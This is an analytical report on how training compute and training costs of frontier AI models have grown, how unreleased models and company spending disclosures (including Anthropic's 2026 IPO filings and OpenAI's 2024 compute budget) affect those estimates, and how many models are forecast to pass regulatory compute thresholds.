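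In Epoch AI's newer list, which runs to September 2025, the two largest outliers in the 2024 study, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are no longer outliers. The list gives them 3.4e20 and 6.5e20 FLOP, both less than the 1.9e21 it gives their predecessor, AlphaGo Lee. The most likely explanation is that the new figures leave out the simulated games. Anyone who reruns the study on current data will get a different answer, even if they make the same choices.

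The study also varied the number of models in the frontier sample from 5 to 20. Growth over the whole period stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, so the choice between top 5 and top 10 makes almost no difference. The test doesn't show how hidden models affect the growth rate, though, because a model missing from the list the samples are drawn from is missing from every sample.

A better test is to fit the line to old data and see how well it predicts later models. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI got growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, a range too wide to be of much use. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of four times a year, it predicted 1e25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023 and 4e25 in December 2023. It puts the models released in those months, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 2e25 and 5e25. The match is encouraging,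 but the figures for those two models are also estimates.

### Why OpenAI found faster growth in 2018

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5 times a year, while Epoch AI's 2024 study found growth of 5.3 times a year for frontier models. If compute had grown at OpenAI's rate from AlexNet in September 2012 until the release of GPT-4, a training run would have used 6e28 FLOP, nearly 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's rate gives 1.8e25 FLOP, close to the estimate, although the data behind that rate included GPT-4.

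A 2022 analysis by the researchers who built Epoch AI's database compared its growth rate with OpenAI's. Across 93 models from AlexNet to February 2022, training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year. When the data was limited to roughly OpenAI's period, 31 models remained and the doubling time fell to 3.7 months, so OpenAI had evidently measured its period correctly. But the interval around that estimate was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes 5.7, so the data from the shorter period could not rule out the slower long-run rate.

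The AlphaGo systems explain part of the contrast. In 2018 they were at the end of the series, where a high point steepens the trend line most. Four years later they were in the first half of the large-model era, where they flattened it. For the large models alone, the doubling time was 3.0 months up to AlphaZero and 8.7 months afterward.

The mix of models on the list also changed. From AlphaZero to early 2022, the doubling time for all models was 4.5 months, so both halves of the data show faster growth than the 5.7-month doubling time for the whole period. This happens because the fitted line drops between the two periods, from about 1e21 FLOP at the end of the first to 5e19 at the start of the second. The 2022 sample had many more small models after 2017, which lowered the middle of the line fitted to the whole period. Changing which models analysts include can therefore alter the estimated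 growth rate even if developers withhold nothing.

### The newest estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives the most recent growth rate for the frontier. Training compute for frontier language models, meaning those among the five largest when released, has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's separate summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four to six for that yearly factor.

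For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives training compute growth of 4.4 times a year in the headline and 4.7 in the results table on the same page, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The analysis assumes that its compute estimates are unbiased. Under the bias formula, the growth estimate would be wrong if the bias grew over time, but not if it stayed constant.

The published frontier growth rate of five times a year is probably best read as a good estimate for 2020 to 2025 and an extrapolation after that, despite the update in November 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI's summary lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. At five times a year, the largest run would be about 4e27 FLOP by early November 2026. Epoch AI also describes the total increase since 2020 as a factor of about 10,000. That takes five years and nine months at the same rate, so a rise that began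 in early 2020 would reach it in late 2025.

### Whether the trend is too slow or too fast

Recorded growth may understate true growth because it leaves out unreleased models, which outsiders cannot measure. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's newest internal model, from November 2026, scores well above its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, on the company's ability index. If such models also use more compute, the gap between the true frontier and the recorded one widens at the end of the series.

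Leaving out unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast AI abilities are improving. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 than before. Adding the company's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9 times. With public models alone, it was still possible to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models were few, but they were the latest points on the trend line and made that argument much harder.

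However, a model's ability does not always track its training compute, as Anthropic's 2026 releases showed. Growth in the largest training runs may also have actually slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed a pause in scaling up pretraining to a temporary glut of other ways to improve models. It also describes companies using a great deal of compute on experiments to find good training recipes before they commit to a long run. On that account, the record for the largest run has stood since July 2025 because developers had better uses for their chips.

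Post-training can also make growth look too slow, even when no models are secret. Suppose an analyst records only pretraining compute over five years. Post-training uses almost no compute in the first four years, but as much as pretraining in the last. The true figure for the last year is then twice the recorded one, and growth of 4.5 times a year appears as 3.9.

There is also good reason to think the estimated growth rate is too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute or cost of recent models, as Anthropic said they did with Claude, the errors fall at the end of the series, where they raise the estimated growth rate most.

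Counting only famous models can also raise the estimated growth rate. The 2024 study found growth of 10.9 times a year when it fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6, compared with 5.3 times a year for all of OpenAI's top models. People tend to remember the flagship models, so a list built from memory would give about twice the growth rate.

Missing small models also raise the fitted growth rate when the sample covers all notable models. Consider a hypothetical sample with five models a year for five years. Each year's models are spread evenly from a hundredth of the average to a hundred times the average, and the average grows 4.5 times a year. The two smallest models from the last year have not yet attracted enough citations to qualify, so the remaining three average ten times the true average for that year. This raises the fitted growth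 rate from 4.5 to 6.5 times a year. The example exaggerates the effect, which fades as papers collect citations. A top-N sample avoids the effect because small models never enter it.

A sample can omit a model and also misestimate the compute of one it includes. If the last of five listed models is a third the size of the hidden one and the analyst mistakenly doubles the listed model's compute, the errors partly cancel and the estimated growth rate is 4.1 times a year. A plausible growth rate is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete or that its estimates are accurate.

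Missing models seem more likely to cause an underestimate of growth in frontier trends that run into 2026, and an overestimate in trends across all notable models. Neither risk seems large for frontier trends that stop in 2025, because the three largest runs known then were all public and their developers were competing to show how much they had scaled up.

### Tests an analyst can run

The easiest test is to refit the trend line without the newest year, and then without each record holder in turn. If the growth rate moves by more than the published interval, the trend depends on a few points, which deserve a closer look. Varying the top-N cutoff and the starting year takes little extra work. In its study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found no significant change between the top 5, top 10 and top 15, and very similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019. These checks can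 show that the trend is sensitive to the choice of sample, but they can't detect the effect of models missing from every version of it.

When models are missing, the growth rate is best given as a range. The analyst fits the line twice, with each private model at the lowest compute the evidence allows and then at the highest. For example, if Mythos Preview is added to the six record holders above as the largest model of 2026, the growth rate falls only from 4.0 to 3.9 at Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1e27 FLOP. At the ends of a "Speculative" range around that guess, the rate is 2.7 (at 3.3e25 FLOP) or 5.6 (at 3e28 FLOP). The 3.3e25 figure is not credible for the largest run of 2026, but much of the range above it is consistent with the public evidence. In a 63-model sample, a thirtyfold error in the newest model's compute changes the rate much less, from 4.2 to 4.0 or 4.4.

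It also helps to work out how large an error in the data would change the conclusion. In a series of five yearly points, a threefold overestimate of the last model would make fourfold annual growth look fivefold. Even estimates with Epoch AI's highest confidence label can be off by that much, so a five-point series can't distinguish the two rates.

To test for release lag, the analyst can refit the trend line using the date of first known internal use wherever one exists. These dates are known for only a few models, most of them recent, and moving only the newest models back in time steepens the line by itself. The analyst should therefore change the dates for the whole sample or for none of it.

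Hardware trends provide a partly independent check on the growth rate. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer runs (1.53). Their product is about 3.6 times a year, against 4.17 for compute measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, because each of the three trends covers a different subset of models. Using only models with all three values raised the product to 4.27 times a year, so gaps in the records alone changed the estimate by more than 0.5. The match between 4.27 and 4.17 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI often calculates a model's compute from the same chip counts and training times.

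Chip sales provide a separate check on the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, the largest run could grow 3.5 times a year while using the same share of new chips. Growth of five times a year would require that share to rise by about 43% annually. This is possible for a while, because the leading developers have been expanding their compute faster than the world total and still use only part of it. An analyst who finds a frontier growth rate of eight or ten times a year for 2026 should look for an overestimate before reporting an acceleration.

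The developers' budgets suggest a similar range. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so the compute these companies can buy is growing by a factor of roughly 6.0 a year at Anthropic and 4.5 at OpenAI. Both figures include chips that serve customers, so they don't show the size of any single training run. But if a company's largest recorded run stays flat for two years while its compute purchases grow at these rates, missing models are the first explanation to check.

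## Measuring spending when some models are never released

A company's budget covers even the models that appear on no list, so it could help measure spending despite secrecy. However, a budget is only one of at least four quantities that people call "the cost of AI".

| Quantity | What it covers | Which unreleased models it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one final run | Chips and electricity for the run that produced one model | All except the model in question, and that one too if nobody can estimate its compute |
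| Cost of developing one model | The final run plus experiments, failed attempts and sometimes staff | All except abandoned versions that led to the model |
| Sum over listed models | The final runs of every model in a data set | Any privately served, internal-only or shelved model without an entry and a cost figure |
| A company's compute bill | Everything the company's chips did | None, but it doesn't show them separately |

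OpenAI's 2026 spending includes whatever it paid to train the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Adding up the training costs of listed models leaves that money out until someone estimates the model's compute.

### What one final run costs

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to measure the first quantity. They started with 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From those, they selected the 41 that were among the ten largest by compute when they were released.

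For each model, the researchers estimated what the chips, servers and networking cost to buy, then worked out how much of that value the run used up. They assumed that hardware loses value because newer chips do more work per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip bought a year before the run starts is then worth 72% of its price. The cost of the run is:

amortized hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

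There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the fraction of its value that a chip loses annually. (With compounding the loss is 28%, a difference the researchers considered small beside the other errors.)

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips for $30,000 each, including servers and networking, and starts a 90-day training run a year later. If the chips lose value at a continuous rate of 0.32 per year, each is worth about $21,700 when the run starts. The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 2,470 chip-years, so it costs 2,470 × $21,700 × 0.32, or about $17 million, compared with $300 million for the whole cluster. Straight-line depreciation over four years gives $18.5 million, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

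The choice between amortized cost and purchase price matters far more. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, the highest in their data, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire.

Amortization also leaves some hardware spending unassigned to any listed model. The cluster in the example loses about $60 million of its value in its second year, and the 90-day run accounts for $17 million of that. The other $43 million covers the rest of the year, when the chips might have trained another of the company's models, run many small experiments or sat idle.

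The amortized cost of the 41 frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, pricing the same chip-hours at historical cloud rental rates roughly doubled the average cost but gave almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year.

Google's chips affect the growth rate more. Google has never sold its own AI chips, called TPUs, so they have no market price. The researchers estimated a price of about $5,000 each, midway between a guess at the manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Without the models trained on TPUs, 22 remain, and the growth rate rises to 3.0 times a year (2.9 in the paper's text).

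Individual cost estimates are much less certain than the trend. The researchers expect their estimates to be within a factor of three or four of the true cost for models trained on purchased chips, and within a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. They could compare their results with reported costs for only two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the researchers estimated $1.5 million at rental prices and $700,000 amortized. Both models were openly released and their developers published unusually full records, so nobody has tested the method on a model like Mythos Preview.

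The researchers projected that, with costs growing 2.4 times a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's lists, provides a rough test of that projection. Its 5e26 FLOP would take about 400 million hours on chips like the H100 at 35% utilization, or $800 million at $2 an hour. If rental prices still overstate amortized cost by a factor of two, the run cost $400 million, compared with the roughly $300 million the trend predicts for July 2025. If any run since then has cost a billion dollars, its developer has not disclosed the compute.

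The kind of training also affects the cost of an operation. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning they assumed lower utilization, 5–20% in the article and 1–10% in its appendix, because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts. On Nvidia's H800 chip at $2 an hour, 1e24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilization and $11 million at 5%. An analyst who prices a private model's reinforcement learning at pretraining rates could understate its cost severalfold.

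### Experiments and failed attempts

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the second quantity, the cost of developing a model from first experiments to publication. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence behind the factor is thin but concrete:

- OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 that took at least 14% as much compute as the main run.
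- The final BLOOM run used only 37% of the energy of the whole project, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- The OPT-175B team put the total at "roughly 2x higher" than its largest run.
- One published estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure has one unit of experimentation for every two of training, and the training share includes some retraining.

For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Staff are a separate cost. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total cost of each of the four models examined this way (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra).

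The factor covers some unreleased models. If a developer trains a full-size version, finds a fault and starts again, the failed run counts toward the cost of the finished model. But the factor leaves out a model that the company shelves without a successor or keeps for its own staff, because that model isn't part of any listed model's development. The evidence comes mostly from models trained between 2020 and 2022, before companies ran reinforcement learning on a large scale.

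### The 2023 estimate and a model nobody could count

An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), covered 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Its method needs less information about each model. It estimates cost by dividing a model's training compute by the number of operations that a dollar of hardware performs over its life, assuming two years of use at 35% utilization.

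For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which performs 1.25e14 operations per second and cost about $11,500 in 2018. Over two years at 35% utilization, each dollar buys about 2.4e17 operations, so GPT-3's 3.1e23 FLOP cost about $1.3 million. The formula leaves out servers and networking, and adding the markups that Cottier and colleagues use for them roughly doubles the figure.

| Study and sample | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
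| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, all systems | 124 | 3.1 times | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| 2023, large-scale systems since late 2015 | 25 | 1.6 times | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| 2024, ten largest at release | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| 2024, the same without Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |

The growth rates of 1.6x and 2.4x per year both describe the most expensive models, but over ten years the first multiplies the cost by about 110 and the second by more than 6,000. The 2023 author attributed the slower growth mainly to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which come at the start of the large-scale series and lower its fitted growth rate, as they do for compute. The series also stopped in mid-2022, and the most expensive system in the data was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million.

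Both studies depend on public information. The 2023 estimates explicitly cover "notable publicly known" systems, and Cottier and colleagues warn of possible biases and gaps. They chose the top-ten rule partly because it doesn't depend on how many small models the database includes, but it still depends on whether the database includes the largest ones.

The 2023 study came out on January 31 of that year and could not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022 but did not release until March 2023. GPT-4 later topped the cost rankings. Even after halving its $40 million figure to remove servers and networking, it cost about six times as much as Minerva. The study's adjusted forecast did allow for omissions like this. It started from a guess of $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, far above what the fitted line for large-scale systems implied.

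### Reading the company's bill

The other approach starts from what a company spends on computing and needs no list of models. Epoch AI used this approach for the growth rates it published on November 18, 2026, which were fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

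The evidence on Anthropic's spending is now unusually good because the company plans to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic made its prospectus public in late September 2026 and has revised it since, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17.

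Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). From 2023 to 2025, this spending grew 4.1 times a year. It reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, a full year's spending would be about $40 billion, and growth since 2023 would be about 4.2 times a year. The fourfold rate therefore doesn't depend on one unusual quarter.

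Filed accounts are a large improvement on what analysts had before. Epoch AI's earlier breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending drew on press reports of "optimistic" internal projections. These showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Operating expenses in the prospectus were $12.65 billion. The projected loss left out depreciation, so the two totals don't cover quite the same things, but that kind of gap is normal when the source is a leak.

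Spending can grow faster than compute. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion on short-term capacity, which the company described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Total spending was 4.8 times what it had been a year earlier. If the short-term capacity cost twice the usual price, and Anthropic had bought none the previous year, its compute grew to only 3.6 times its earlier level.

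Reported spending can also grow more slowly than the amount of hardware a company acquires. Anthropic has started to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Accountants record rent as an expense once the capacity is available, but spread the price of a purchased chip over its life. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and writes them off over five years reports $2 billion a year, though it paid the full amount at the start. An analyst comparing 2026 with 2028 will need to check how much of its compute Anthropic owned in each year.

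The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because the company has not published a registration statement. It spent roughly $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, by estimates discussed below, and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). If OpenAI spends what it promised, its compute spending will have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. Leaked accounts for 2025 are consistent with a figure between those two. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest compute supplier, but some of the payments may not have been for compute.

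OpenAI's bill omits some spending on its models because Microsoft has run them in its own products and paid for that computing itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, and has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. The omitted spending was for serving customers, so the omission doesn't hide any training runs.

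The top-down method works best for companies that do little besides AI, and is harder to apply to a laboratory inside a larger company. Google's accounts cover its search engine, its cloud customers and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among them. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

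### OpenAI in 2024, from both directions

Epoch AI combined the two methods for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI rented nearly all its computing that year, so its cloud bills covered almost all the compute it used. According to documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and that journalists later saw, it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, as part of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted the full cost as $2 billion.

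Epoch AI estimated spending on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. This window starts later than the spending period because a company pays for a run some months before the model comes out.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total of about $480 million. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $390 million. GPT-4o, at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, comes to about $35 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization. For the o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI added 1–30% of the compute of their presumed base models, so each base model is counted only once.

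| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Billions of dollars | How analysts know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 1.8 | Press reports of company documents |
| Final runs of released models | 0.5 | Estimated model by model |
| All other research and development | 4.5 | What is left over |
| Total | 6.8 | |

The summed cost of the listed models is 7% of OpenAI's compute bill and just under 10% of its spending on research and development (R&D). The estimate of the remaining R&D spending depends on the assumption about research compute. If "multiple years" meant three, OpenAI spent $3 billion on research compute and the estimate rises to $5.5 billion.

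Scaling up by the development factor closes little of the gap. The released models cost about $1.1 billion to develop at the median factor of 2.2, and $1.9 billion at a factor of four, the top of the range. That leaves $3.1 billion to $3.9 billion of R&D compute unexplained. Either companies now experiment far more than they did in the GPT-3 era, or they use much of their R&D compute for work that leads to no particular model, and probably both are true.

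### Why the remainder isn't all hidden models

Going by cost alone, $4.5 billion would pay for eleven more training runs the size of GPT-4.5's. But there are explanations other than secret models for most of that sum.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide the best evidence. Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending, which was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over the latest twelve months available for each. Unlike OpenAI, they publish most of their models. If unreleased models accounted for the R&D compute left after final runs, little should be left at these two companies. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. A company can therefore publish most of its models and still spend more than three-quarters of its R&D compute on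 something other than their final runs.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the estimated training cost of its video generator Hailuo 02, which ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which strengthens the point because it leaves more of the spending unexplained at a company with few secrets. Three companies are still a small sample.

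According to Denain and Wu, compute also goes to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas before a company commits to a long run, and training models that are never released. Some of the money buys no operations because chips sit idle between experiments, after crashes and while researchers debug. This other work therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the dollars.

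They also explain in a note why they left out models that the three companies served directly to customers without a public release. They argue that this hardly affects the result, because the companies probably either released their largest models or made the private ones with a little extra training on the base models behind released ones. This seems right for 2024 and 2025. Even a hidden model as expensive as GPT-4.5 would raise final runs' share at OpenAI from 9.6% to about 17%, still a minority.

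It is a poor assumption for 2026. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to about 200 organizations without releasing it, and nobody has suggested that it was a small addition to an older model. Anyone repeating the calculation for Anthropic should add a line for such models, even if the estimate is a wide range.

### How much room Anthropic's accounts leave

Anthropic's IPO filing reports the cost of serving paying customers separately but breaks out little else. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving those customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

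Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. A 1e26 FLOP run costs about $160 million at $2 an hour and 35% utilization, or about $560 million if heavy reinforcement learning lowered utilization to 10%. The $5.93 billion would pay for 37 runs at the lower cost or 11 at the higher, so the released models must account for a small part of the total, as they did at OpenAI. The accounts don't show how much of the rest went into the internal models on Anthropic's charts.

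The part of spending that could include unreleased models is also growing quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the cost of serving customers rose 2.3 times, while the estimate for training, research and internal use rose 4.9 times. The faster growth would fit equally well with the company training more models that it doesn't release or with its staff using Claude for more of their work, since the accounts put both in the same category. A heavily used internal-only model adds to that category through both its training and its use.

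Idle capacity could also inflate a top-down estimate of R&D compute, which would count the unused chips as research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Little of that capacity was probably idle in 2026, because Anthropic reported that customers wanted more compute than it had. But if demand falls short in a later year, the bill will keep growing while the chips do less.

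The accounts can limit the size of a single private run, which benchmark scores and guesses can't. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in late February 2026. The company's whole compute bill for 2025, plus two months at the average rate for the first half of 2026, comes to about $10.3 billion. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, that buys 6.5e27 FLOP, about half the 1.2e28 that the chip counts allow. If Anthropic paid only $1 an hour, the accounts would no longer give a tighter limit than the chip counts. The budget could still have covered a 1e27 FLOP run, the size that Ryan Greenblatt guessed, which would have cost $1.6 billion at the higher price, or about 15% of the money spent over those fourteen months.

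The difference between the two growth rates, 2.4 times a year for frontier runs and three to four times for company bills, is weaker evidence of hidden models than it looks. The first rate covers the whole industry from 2016 to 2023, and the second covers two fast-growing companies, mostly after 2023. If both rates held at a company whose bill grew fourfold a year, a final run that took 10% of the bill this year would take about 2% in three years. The gap between the company's bill and the cost of its listed models would widen even if it released every model it trained.

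### What companies would have to disclose

MiniMax and Z.ai separate R&D spending from the cost of serving customers. This gave Denain and Wu their denominator, but they still had to estimate the cost of the final training runs from outside the companies. Anthropic discloses less about this split. It manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it divides the cost between training, research and serving.

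A useful disclosure would report chip-hours as well as dollars, because prices differ so much between long and short contracts. It would divide both among five uses: final training runs of released models, final training runs of unreleased models, other research, running models for the company's own staff, and idle time on paid-for chips. A company could publish these totals without naming any model or describing how it trained one.

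Epoch AI's definition of a final run depends on release, so the second of the five uses would need a different one, perhaps based on size. For example, companies could report any single run that used at least a tenth as much compute as their largest released model. This would include a shelved flagship and an internal-only model trained from scratch, and exclude the thousands of small experiments. It would also include large derisking runs, which are trials for a final run and can be nearly as big.

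Reporting would also need a rule for models released in a later year than they were trained. OpenAI would have reported GPT-4 as unreleased at the end of 2022 and as released at the end of 2023. Unless companies revised the earlier year's figures, analysts who add up several years would count the training run twice.

With those totals, analysts could reconcile OpenAI's spending without guessing about unreleased models. Suppose the company had reported 100 million chip-hours on unreleased final runs in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, those runs would have cost $200 million, raising the share of R&D compute that went into finished models from 9.6% to 13.6%. The remaining $4.3 billion would then be research, internal use and idle time.

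## Forecasting how many models will pass a compute threshold

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, so governments want to know how many models will pass 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP in the next few years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds as a first filter. Passing one would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, whose results would help decide which safety measures are appropriate. The regulator therefore needs more staff as more models pass.

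Omitting a model above a compute threshold always lowers the count by one, even if it hardly changes the estimated growth rate. In the six-year example in the section on growth rates, hiding Grok 4 lowered estimated growth only from 4.0 to 3.8 times a year. But Epoch AI's list of notable models up to September 2025 has three above 1e26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), so hiding Grok 4 cuts that count by a third.

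### Dividing up the industry's compute

In their April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning start from all the compute the industry uses for AI and assume it grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. They allocate 40% of it, falling to 30% in later years, to training publicly released models. The remainder covers everything else AI chips do. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes.

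If released models get 1e28 FLOP in some year, and a fifth of that, 2e27 FLOP, goes to models of about 2e26 FLOP each, that is enough for ten such models. Repeating the division for each model size above the threshold and adding the results gives the year's count.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 1e26 (90% intervals). It forecasts 24 models above 1e26 by the end of 2026. Each year adds more models than the last because the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. If the threshold instead covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

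The most important assumption here is the share of compute that goes to released models, because it determines how much compute the forecast excludes for private models. The assumed 30% may be too high. In Denain and Wu's reconstruction of OpenAI's 2024 spending, the final runs of released models accounted for only 7% of compute spending. That figure covers one company and is measured in dollars, so it can't replace an industry-wide share of operations. But if the right share were 7%, and the mix of model sizes stayed the same, the forecast of 45 to 148 models would fall to about 10 to 35. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and similar figures from other developers would let forecasters replace the assumption with data.

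The growth assumption also looks high compared with the growth in quarterly sales of AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at 2.5 times a year. Over three years, the difference between the two rates would compound to a factor of 4.4.

Kumar and Manning back-tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023. No known model had passed 1e26 FLOP by then (Gemini 1.0 Ultra came closest, at 5e25), so they could test the method only at lower thresholds.

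### Working down from the largest run

Epoch AI published its forecast a month later. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from the price of the cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. For early 2025, it assumes a cluster of about $3 billion, H100 chips at $24,000 to $48,000 each including servers and networking, and a run of 100 days. With mid-range values for price, speed and utilization, this gives about 83,000 chips and 3.5e26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 3.

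The researchers next placed the other models below the largest one. They took all notable models from 2010 to 2024 with a compute figure, measured how far each was from the trend, and rescaled the results so that the largest run equals one. They then adjusted the top of this distribution so that the right number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the median scenario, 11 models a year meet this definition by 2030. Kumar and Manning's figure for 2025, using the same definition, is already higher, at 14 to 16 a year.

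Finally, the researchers extrapolated the number of notable models per year, which has grown 18% annually, and drew that many models at random from the distribution. In early 2025, a model needed 29% of the largest run's compute to pass 1e26 FLOP. By 2030, the largest run is projected to be more than a thousand times bigger, and an average notable model would pass the threshold.

| Epoch AI's scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models a year by 2030 | Above 1e26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 |
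| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | About 80 | 528 |

The researchers say the median scenario continues the historical trend, in which cluster spending has grown about threefold a year. But going from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 requires spending to grow only about 2.3-fold a year. They had lowered the 2030 figure from roughly $300 billion after working out how much electricity all the projected runs would need. The discrepancy hardly affects the count of models above 1e26 FLOP, because the frontier would be far above that level in either case, but it would affect a count at 1e28.

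In the first years, the forecast depends most on how many models are near the frontier. By 2030 that input hardly matters, and the total number of models per year matters much more. The shape of the distribution is important throughout, and replacing the 2010 pattern with the 2017 one can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

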